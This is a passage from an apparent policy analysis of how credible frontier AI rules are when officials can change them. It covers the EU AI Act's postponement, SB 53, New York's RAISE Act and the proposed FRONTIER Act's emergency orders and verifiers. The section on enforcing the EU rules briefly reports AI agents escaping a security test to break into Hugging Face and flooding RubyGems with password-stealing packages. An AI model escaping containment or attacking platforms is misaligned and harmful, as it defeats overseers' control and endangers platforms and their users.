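Under these decisions, an agency that required frontier developers to build testing laboratories could later drop the rule, but it would have to address the money companies had already spent on them.

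### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can cancel a recent regulation under the Congressional Review Act without giving reasons. The agency then cannot reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it. The next Congress can cancel a regulation issued in the last months of a presidency. Congress had canceled only one rule this way before 2017, and it canceled sixteen in Trump's first term.

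It is hard to know how different a new rule has to be from one that Congress canceled. In 2017 Congress canceled a rule that made oil and mining companies disclose payments to foreign governments. Another law still required such a rule, so the Securities and Exchange Commission issued a weaker one in 2020. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a rule on reporting data breaches, although Congress had canceled a broader privacy rule with similar provisions.

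For frontier AI, the ban on reissuing could turn a quick reversal into a lasting one. If Congress canceled a testing rule because the danger seemed remote, and a model then caused serious harm, the agency might need a new statute before it could restore the rule.

### Where these limits stop

| Action | Must officials justify a change to a court? | What can still stop them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regulation | Yes | Courts and the Congressional Review Act |
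| Executive order | No, because the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act | A claim that the order breaks a statute or the Constitution |
| Voluntary scheme | Usually not, because there is no binding decision to challenge | Companies that refuse to take part |
| Export control | No, because the 2018 law exempts it | A claim that Commerce exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution |

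The main federal steps on frontier AI since 2023 have been executive orders, voluntary schemes and export controls. Officials could therefore revoke Biden's order, restrict Fable and reopen chip sales without having to give the reasons *State Farm* requires. An agency that carries out an executive order through an ordinary regulation still has to give reasons for that regulation.

### The case for discretion

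Attackers can exploit a weakness in an AI model within hours of finding it, so officials would often act too late if they had to finish an ordinary regulation first. Officials may also have information they can't publish. If the government revealed the threshold for a covered frontier model, a developer could design a model to fall just below it, and a hostile government would learn what American agencies worry about.

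Discretion also lets officials correct mistakes quickly. The ban on the H20 lasted about four months. By contrast, the government first proposed automatic crash protection for cars in 1969 and did not settle the requirement until 1984, after the Supreme Court had sent the matter back.

The argument from speed is strongest in the first weeks of an emergency. It hardly applies to the share of chip revenue, which Trump and Huang could have negotiated at any time. The need for secrecy is a good reason to hide the details of a hacking test, but not to show the rules for voluntary access to only some developers. The administration corrected the H20 ban within months, but Nvidia had already taken its $4.5 billion charge.

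### Safeguards that keep the speed

Other areas of law let officials act first and justify themselves soon afterwards. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days and the judge can extend it only for good cause. The Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a dangerous new drug for two years while the agency goes through the ordinary procedure.

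War on the Rocks proposes that Congress create a similar system for frontier models by law. The government would need an independently validated finding and a written decision to keep a restriction in place. The restriction would lapse if officials missed their deadlines, and courts could review the result. Commerce could still have restricted Fable on June 12, but would have had to defend the evidence within weeks.

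Written reasons can work even when the evidence is secret. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court held that Ralls had a constitutional right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence. Officials should write down their reasons when they decide, because reasons invented during a lawsuit are poor evidence of why they acted.

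Equal treatment slows policymaking even less. The White House could publish the framework for voluntary access, leaving out its classified thresholds, and give every covered developer the same briefing. Congress could set any chip export fee by statute, within the constitutional limits, so that no company had to bargain for its own rate.

Recording contacts would make it easier to see whose views reached the president, and would not prevent the president from taking calls. The White House office that reviews regulations already publishes a log of its meetings with outside groups. If it also logged contacts about executive orders, the public would know who had called before May 21 and could compare their requests with the final text.

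Most of these safeguards need a statute, since a president who adopted them by executive order could drop them in a day. The independent check is their weak point because, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably fire the head of an agency that refused to validate a finding. Judges are harder to remove. A special federal court has reviewed secret surveillance requests since the late 1970s, but it usually hears only the government's side. A court for frontier AI would also need to hear from the developer.

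## Are rules written to last any more credible?

Lawmakers usually need months or years to change a statute, so companies might expect its duties and deadlines to hold. The European Union's AI Act is a good test of that expectation because it has no expiry date and lawmakers set its deadlines years in advance. In July 2026, nine days before most of the remaining duties were due to begin, the EU published a second law that postponed many of them.

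### The duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a product that people use, such as software that ranks job applicants. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which can affect people's safety or rights. A model is a component of a system, such as the models that power ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt only with systems, and lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

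According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs to this stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

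These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Both the duties and the power to fine took effect on the timetable that lawmakers had set in 2024.

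### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause the act for two years. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that "there is no stop the clock". Four months later the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. National governments approved it on June 29, but it became law only in late July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes as the very last minute. Until then, a cautious company had to keep preparing for a deadline that would probably move.

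The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards detailing how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member countries had told the Commission who their contact point would be, although the deadline was August 2025. Neither reason involved new evidence about the dangers of AI.

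The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, but Parliament's committees insisted on fixed dates, according to Klarvo, a company that sells compliance tools. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, either lawmakers will have to pass another law or regulators will have to enforce rules that companies do not know how to follow.

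A postponement can also have lasting effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Hiring software that a company first sells in 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, although it would have had to comply from the start under the old timetable. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

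Banks welcomed the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules (Clancy, 2026), but companies that had already prepared had less reason to. Suppose a bank spent €1 million to be ready by August 2026. At 10 percent interest, a rival that spends the same sum in December 2027 gains about €120,000 by waiting, so the delay modestly rewards the company that doubted the deadline.

Some companies may have lost much more. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude software that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product and whose failure would not endanger anyone. A manufacturer that had prepared such software for the high-risk rules may have wasted most of what it spent.

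The rules may change again. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" because it leaves in place what Raposo sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. Companies that agree have a reason to keep lobbying until the new deadlines arrive.

### What bent and what held

| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it | What had happened by early December 2026 |
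| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Parliament and national governments, by a new law | They began in August 2025, as planned. |
| Fines for model providers | The same | The AI Office gained this power in August 2026, as planned. |
| Duties on separate high-risk systems, such as hiring software | The same | Lawmakers moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027. |
| Duties on high-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | The same | Lawmakers moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028. |
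| Hidden marks on AI-generated content | The same | Systems already on sale got four more months, until December 2, 2026. |
| Banned practices | The same | Lawmakers added bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. |
| Computing threshold for the strictest model duties | The Commission, unless Parliament or national governments object | It is still 10²⁵. |

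How hard a rule was to change legally was a poor guide to whether it would change. Lawmakers changed dates that only a new law could change, while the Commission kept the threshold for "systemic" AI models, which it could have changed itself. France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later it still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

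The rules on models probably held because they were easier to put into practice. They cover few companies and have one main enforcer, the AI Office, so there was no need to wait for 27 governments. Independent experts also drafted a code of practice in 2025 to show providers how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

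Experts can revise the code without a new law. The code is voluntary, but a company that ignores it must show in some other way that it meets its duties. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes formally, on the grounds that they have "limited legal effect".

The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts for five years from August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, it then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the national governments object at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke the power at any time, or block a particular change within three months, a period they can extend to six.

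The act also requires the Commission to reconsider the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year and to publish wider reports from 2028, according to the European Commission's *Article 112*. The Omnibus did not result from these wider reviews, and it postponed the duties but not the reports. A report on whether to extend the list of high-risk areas is due by August 2, 2028. On that date, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will have applied for only eight months, and the rules for systems inside products will just be starting to apply.

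### Enforcing the rules that held

The model rules started on time, but companies may still doubt that the AI Office will enforce them. OpenAI reported to the AI Office that its agents had escaped a security test in July 2026 and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But it did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. The Institute for Law & AI's commentary *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests that unclear wording may be part of the reason.

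Lawmakers wrote the act's definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on models. The definition covers deaths, serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so a cyberattack that damages only data may not count. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. Although the definition stayed the same, companies still could not be sure what they had to report.

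The AI Office also has to decide how strictly to enforce the rules. The Commission intends to talk with providers first and use its formal powers if that fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Soares reports that the office has 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. In an open letter before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners warned that "the credibility of the entire regime depends on penalties being used" where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

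Punishing American companies may also bring retaliation. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The EU therefore faces time inconsistency, since it may threaten a fine and later prefer not to impose it.

### Rigid rules for passing designs

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that the AI Act's drafters repeatedly wrote rules for current technology, which then changed. They first focused on systems built for one purpose, but attention then shifted to general-purpose models. They added a threshold based on the computing power used in training, but developers then improved their models by letting them compute for longer before answering, which the threshold does not count. Leicht makes a similar criticism of California's vetoed SB 1047.

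Lawmakers cannot easily see such changes coming. Developers can use the same chips for many designs, so the growth of data centers doesn't show which design will come next. Effects on jobs or safety are better evidence, but they may appear only after a sudden jump in ability, when it is too late to prepare. Leicht concludes that governments do not yet know enough to regulate AI comprehensively, though they can usefully require transparency and protect whistleblowers.

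This is mainly an argument about bad policy, but it also matters for credibility. If a definition will clearly go out of date, companies will expect lawmakers to reopen the law and will hold back some compliance spending. Reopening a law also puts the rest of it at risk. The Omnibus was mainly about dates, but lawmakers also used it to relax a duty to train staff in using AI and to move machinery out of the act's main requirements.

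The earlier laboratory example can show the size of this effect. The laboratory costs 100 and saves a company 30 a year while a testing law stands. Suppose that each year there is a one in four chance that the technology outgrows the law's definition of a frontier model. If only the legislature can update the definition, it has to reopen the law. Suppose that the testing duty disappears in half of those cases. The duty then has a 0.875 chance of surviving each year, and the laboratory is worth about 117. If an agency can update the definition, and the duty disappears in only one case in ten, the yearly chance of survival is 0.975 and the laboratory is worth 234. In this example, making the definition easier to change doubles the laboratory's value.

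However, the agency has to use its power only to keep the definition current. If companies expect it to raise the threshold whenever a large developer complains, the advantage disappears.

The European postponement is weaker evidence for this argument than it first appears. The EU delayed the high-risk rules because standards and authorities were not ready, not because AI had outgrown the rules. The threshold, which fits Leicht's description much better, has not changed, but it may still lose credibility. If it covers dozens of models and the AI Office concentrates on the few most capable, as Touzet recommends, the other providers will learn that officials do not apply the rule as written.

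### California and New York

California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and only the legislature can change it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature can ignore its recommendations, and the act provides no quick way to adopt them. Large developers must also review their safety plans at least once a year.

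SB 53 faced pressure to change within its first year. LawAI points out that three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident apply only after physical harm has happened, so a company does not have to report the theft of its model weights unless the theft causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in might not have been reportable either. In an executive order, California's governor told state officials to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers such incidents. LawAI wants the state's emergency services office to be able to add new kinds of incident by regulation. It also proposes covering all of a frontier developer's models, including those below the threshold.

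A company can be fairly sure that SB 53 will change, but this gives it little reason to delay hiring a reporting team, because most of the proposed changes would add to the team's work. Doubt about how a duty will be worded discourages compliance much less than doubt about whether the duty will exist.

New York rewrote its RAISE Act before it took effect. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, dropped the ban and brought the act closer to SB 53. They also created an office in the state's financial regulator that will publish yearly reports.

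The amended act is weaker but probably more credible. Companies have less reason to fight small fines, and a developer that complies with SB 53 has already done much of the work needed to comply. A company that prepared for the original version would still need most of its incident reporting system.

Similar laws in several states protect against one legislature changing its mind, but Congress could displace them all at once. How much this threat matters to companies depends on what would replace the state laws. Suppose Congress has a one in five chance each year of overriding a state testing law. If nothing replaces the law, the laboratory is worth 80 and the company does not build it. If three in four overriding laws would impose the same testing duty, the yearly chance of losing the duty is one in twenty, and the laboratory is worth 190.

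The time-limited preemption in the Great American AI Act came with federal standards, so it would have changed who enforced the rules more than whether rules existed. SB 53 also prepares for a federal role, since California can let developers meet its incident reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule. Preemption poses the greatest risk to people, such as whistleblowers, who rely on parts of a state law that Congress might leave out.

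### Postponing a law or never passing one

The AI Act's defenders can reply that a postponed law is still better than none. The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems will begin on December 2, 2027, unless Parliament and the national governments agree to another delay. Without the act, supporters would have to win approval for those duties from the start. The original act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, while the Omnibus that postponed the duties took eight months. The EU also kept the parts that were ready, including the model rules and an AI Office that can demand documents after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

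This is a good reply if the duties are worth having and the delay happens only once. Otherwise, companies may learn to wait. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and then postponed its start from February to June 2026, so even a signed statute does not guarantee that its first deadline will hold.

Suppose complying with a law costs a company 100, and spending the money a year later saves it 9 in interest. If it misses a deadline that holds, it loses 40 in fines and sales. Waiting then saves money on average only if the chance of another postponement is more than about three in four. One delay is unlikely to make a company that confident. But if officials are lenient and missing the deadline costs only 10, a chance of just over one in ten is enough.

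The EU can therefore recover from one postponement if it enforces the next deadline. To do that fairly, it needs the standards to be ready in time, which the Omnibus directs the Commission to ensure. If they are late again, the companies that put off compliance will again have been right to wait.

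## Can a rule be easy to change and still be believed?

A company deciding whether to build a testing laboratory needs to know who can change the test, on what grounds, how quickly, and what will happen to money it has already spent. A law can settle those questions for years and leave the test itself open, because the company can manage without knowing exactly what next year's test will be.

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that debates about AI law concentrate on what the rules should be and neglect the institutions and procedures that produce them. One of Hadfield's proposals, first made with two colleagues in 2023, is a national registry. Developers of the most advanced models would have to tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested each model and what they know about its risks. The threshold for registration started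 just above GPT-4, then the largest model, and was based on the limit of the government's knowledge rather than on an estimate of where danger began. Hadfield expected the threshold to move, which would change the list of models covered but not the duty to register.

Commercial buyers would have to check that a model had a valid registration, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work, so suspending a registration would stop sales quickly. That makes the scheme very easy to tighten, and developers' trust in it would depend on the grounds and procedure for suspension.

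### Ways to make change predictable

Lawmakers have several tools for limiting how a rule changes without fixing its content:

- A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that tightens, relaxes or ends a rule once events satisfy it.
- A scheduled review sets the dates on which officials reconsider a rule, and it can rule out changes in between.
- A notice period makes officials wait between announcing a change and applying it.
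- A prospective change applies only to new models or new investments, so older ones keep their old terms.
- Protection for early compliers, such as a partial refund, helps companies that prepared before they had to.
- A costly override lets officials depart from the rule if they accept a penalty or explain themselves in public.
- Automatic lapse ends a measure unless officials renew it on fresh evidence.

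The laboratory from the earlier examples shows how much notice can matter. It costs 100 and saves 30 a year, but with a one in five chance of repeal each year it is worth only 80, so the company does not build it. If a repeal takes effect only after one more year of savings, the laboratory is worth 100. With two more years it is worth 118, and the company builds it, even though Congress is just as likely to repeal the law. A refund of 50 on repeal has a similar effect, making the laboratory worth about 113.

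If lawmakers give notice before relaxing a rule, they keep it in force for a year or two after deciding it is useless. If they give notice before tightening one, the public stays exposed in the meantime to whatever the new rule would have prevented. A company that has already built the laboratory wants notice before lawmakers relax the rule, while one that has built nothing wants notice before they tighten it.

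Solar subsidies offer a test of rule changes that apply only to future cases. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed each new solar plant a fixed price for its electricity for 20 years. The government repeatedly cut the price for later plants, and from 2012 it did so every month, using a formula based on how much capacity developers had recently installed. The price for a new small rooftop system fell by about three quarters between 2004 and 2014. But each plant kept its original price, and developers installed more than seven gigawatts a year from 2010 to 2012. Spain offered generous prices in 2007, then cut payments to plants that were already running, and investors filed dozens of international arbitration claims.

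Germany changed its terms more often than Spain did and kept its investors. A comparison of two countries doesn't prove much, though, and Spain had made promises it could not easily afford.

Letting existing projects keep their old terms is harder to justify for safety rules, because an old AI model that keeps its old safety standard might endanger people, while an old solar plant that keeps its old price does not. For frontier AI it makes more sense to protect what a developer has already spent than to exempt its old models from new standards. A regulator could, for instance, let the developer use a test it has already paid for until the end of the year.

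### Formulas that governments obeyed or overrode

Switzerland has taxed heating oil and gas for their carbon emissions since 2008. The government set emissions targets in advance and stated how far the tax would rise if the country missed them. The tax started at 12 francs per ton of carbon dioxide and rose in steps to 96 francs by 2018. In June 2021 voters rejected a new climate law that would have allowed much higher rates. The following January the tax rose to 120 francs anyway, because emissions in 2020 were above the target in the existing law.

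In *Designing and Evaluating a U.S. Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanism* (2020), Marc Hafstead and Roberton Williams simulated similar formulas, which raise a carbon tax automatically when emissions exceed a planned path. They found that such formulas could make future emissions much more predictable. Companies are then less certain about the tax rate, though they can forecast it by watching emissions. Hafstead and Williams assume that the government lets the formula run.

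A 1997 law automatically cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, whenever spending on doctors' services grew faster than a target. One cut took effect in 2002. From 2003 Congress blocked the cuts 17 times, and in 2015 it repealed the formula, when the next cut would have been about 21 percent.

The Swiss formula raised a tax in modest steps and returned most of the money to residents and businesses. Medicare's formula let postponed cuts pile up until politicians would not accept them. A trigger that shuts down a popular AI model would resemble the Medicare formula, and companies could reasonably expect officials to override it. A trigger that requires an extra audit would be more like the Swiss formula.

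In *Carbon Tax Review and Updating* (2020), the economist Joseph Aldy prefers scheduled votes to a formula for updating a carbon tax. Every five years, the president would recommend a new rate based on studies by federal agencies, and Congress would vote yes or no without amendments. Politicians would still make the decision, but they could no longer avoid it simply by never holding a vote. Five years is probably too long between reviews of a frontier AI rule, but a guaranteed vote would also work every year.

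### The FRONTIER Act's ordinary rules

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses most of these tools. The bill would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of overseeing models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to PRIA's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*. They introduced it on July 23, after spending seven weeks revising part of the Great American AI Act draft. Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor, promised developers "clear rules of the road", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

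The bill was still a proposal in early December 2026. In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September committee session to amend it and, after the Hugging Face break-in, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lori Trahan later produced a revised version that would leave stronger state laws alone. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it dies and its sponsors must introduce it again.

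The July text gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main regulations and requires notice and comment, which export controls can skip. That is a tight deadline for a slow procedure. The Under Secretary could still invoke the good cause exception and issue an interim final rule, but courts rarely accept a deadline alone as good cause.

The Under Secretary must also review the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans at least once a year. Officials may update the requirements whenever they think it appropriate, so companies can't count on a year without changes. A stricter requirement could bind developers after the usual 30 days.

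The bill treats its coverage thresholds differently. Every two years the Under Secretary must decide whether to raise them and must publish the reasons. A higher threshold takes effect at least 180 days after the final regulation and applies only to later obligations. Raising a threshold only frees companies from duties, so the delay does little for developers. It mainly helps auditors who would lose customers and people who want oversight to last longer.

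The Under Secretary cannot lower a threshold. This reassures smaller developers, because no official could bring them under the law without a vote in Congress. But training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 9 × 10²⁶ calculations today, and the number needed falls by two thirds each year. In two years a developer could build a model with the same ability using 10²⁶ calculations, and the law would not cover it.

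The bill tells officials to consider gains in efficiency when they set the thresholds, and such gains would usually be a reason to lower them. A threshold that can only be raised suits Hadfield's registry, which tracks the largest models because the government knows least about them, but it doesn't suit the bill's stated aim of covering the models that pose a catastrophic risk. A better compromise would let officials lower a threshold if they gave a year's notice and published a finding that cheaper models had become dangerous.

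### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in SB 53, that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. An order goes through four stages:

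1. The secretary serves a provisional order, which binds the company at once. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing that the danger is too close.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, show the company the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
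3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding before then.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

Every order must state the criteria for ending it. The secretary has to lift the order once the company meets those criteria or the danger stops being imminent, and must answer a request for release within 14 days. The criteria make it harder for officials to keep adding demands, which a company might fear if it had to negotiate for release. They also help customers judge how long a model will be unavailable.

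If Commerce had used such a power against Anthropic's models on June 12, the provisional order would have lapsed by July 27 unless officials had defended a written finding. The bill would also have ruled out the method Commerce did use, by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other action taken on that ground.

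But Commerce could still restrict a model because a rival government might benefit from it, without mentioning a risk of 50 deaths. The bill covers actions that rest "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a judge might find that it applies anyway, but only after a lawsuit. Congress could narrow this gap by applying the same deadlines to any order that takes a released model off the market for safety or security reasons.

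No judge could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional, so an order that lapsed on day 45 would probably never reach a judge. A secretary could threaten a company with a 45-day shutdown just before a launch to get something from it. The bill limits this by barring a second provisional order on substantially the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed, and by requiring the secretary to send Congress each order within three days. Still, the hearing officer works for the secretary whose order is in dispute. The bill could let a judge hear an urgent challenge within two weeks, as judges do with temporary restraining orders, without delaying the provisional order.

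Renewal could also become routine. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, and presidents have continued the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Section 8 does not limit the number of renewals either. But its renewals should be harder to approve without scrutiny, because the secretary must publish each one with reasons and the company can challenge it in court.

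| Feature of the bill | Whom it reassures | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice and comment for regulations | Developers and critics, who can object before a rule binds | Speed |
| Thresholds that can only rise | Smaller developers | Coverage of cheaper models that become dangerous |
| 180 days' notice of a higher threshold | Auditors, and the public | Quick relief for developers that no longer need oversight |
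| Orders that lapse | A developer under an order | Protection if officials are slow and the danger is real |
| Release criteria in each order | Developers and their customers | Officials' freedom to demand something new later |
| One federal route for emergencies | Developers | Other agencies' power to act on the same danger |
| No early court review | People who want a dangerous model stopped at once | A prompt check on mistaken or abusive orders |

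In the earlier model of an escape clause, an override worked only if using it burdened officials more than they gained by relaxing the rule in ordinary times. Here the burdens are the written finding, the hearing and the notice to Congress, but they apply to tightening the rule. An Under Secretary who wanted to be lenient with a developer could ask for few extra assessments and would not have to publish a reason.

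### Private verifiers who update the tests

The bill would also give private organizations part of the job of updating the rules. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess them at least every six months. Each verifier would propose its own tests and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if new technology made its methods obsolete.

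This is a smaller version of what Hadfield calls a regulatory market, in which private companies compete to provide regulatory services. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", in *What They're Saying*, which Lori Trahan's office compiled from favorable reactions to the bill. A verifier could replace a test in weeks, while an agency would need months to amend a regulation.

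Developers would know that a verifier was coming every six months, but not exactly what it would test. The verifier's standard is also loose. A company's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two honest verifiers could disagree about that for any powerful model. Because the duty would be stable but its content hard to predict, it would help a company decide whether to hire a permanent safety team more than whether to buy a machine for a particular test.

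The larger risk is that verifiers will go easy on the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities whose issuers had paid for the ratings. Verifiers of frontier AI would have only a handful of possible customers, so losing one could be ruinous. The bill addresses this with rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier could also lose its license if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill weakens another incentive to be strict by protecting verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few insurers might cover verifiers without that protection, but with it, the incentive has to come mainly from the threat of losing a license.

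An administration that disliked the requirement could also block it without changing the law. The requirement begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with capacity to take a client, so the administration could license nobody. Congress could fix this by setting a date after which developers must hire an auditor that meets minimum standards.

States would be the natural backup if federal officials stalled, but as soon as the July text became law, it would stop them from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

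Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a separate frontier AI framework in October 2026. Londono (2026) reviewed it for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* and argued that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the costly and confusing patchwork of state laws with one statute. A single statute is cheaper to follow, but if Congress removes the state laws, developers and auditors have to trust one federal office to keep the system running, and officials could stall it without a vote. The argument for a single statute is therefore much stronger if its duties begin automatically.

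### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes a different way to keep up with the technology, by applying rules to companies instead of individual models. The rules would cover companies based on a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. Much of the risk depends on how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its secrets and how it uses unreleased models internally, and regulators can learn little about that from a model's training.

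A spending threshold should also be easier to believe. It doesn't go out of date when developers find a new way to train models, so lawmakers have less reason to reopen the law. A company can tell years in advance that it will cross the threshold, and its status doesn't change with each model release.

The FRONTIER Act mixes the two approaches. It applies only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the number of duties each company has depends on its revenue and AI spending over the past three years. A company that moves into a higher group has 90 days to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. It cannot avoid the threshold by splitting itself up, because affiliates are counted together.

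But the audits apply only to companies that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. A company that spent $10 billion on research and sold nothing would have to report serious incidents but would escape the audits, even if its unreleased models were the most dangerous in the world. Dropping the revenue test would solve this problem without affecting many small companies, since few of them spend $1 billion on AI in three years.

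A spending threshold misses frugal developers like DeepSeek and companies that cheaply modify someone else's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best for duties that concern a whole organization, such as security and whistleblowing, and less well for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

### What should the trigger measure?

Late in 2026, two leading developers disagreed about how to measure progress. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

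Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If the words that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ... + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gave each correct word a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

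Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. It is a single number that changes gradually as models improve, and an outsider with access to the model could easily check it on text written after the model's training. It also doesn't require agreement on which abilities are dangerous.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected to perplexity, the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. This training can make a model far better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so developers could keep improving their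 models in ways the limit does not count.

| Trigger | What an outsider can check | How a dangerous model could stay below it |
| --- | --- | --- |
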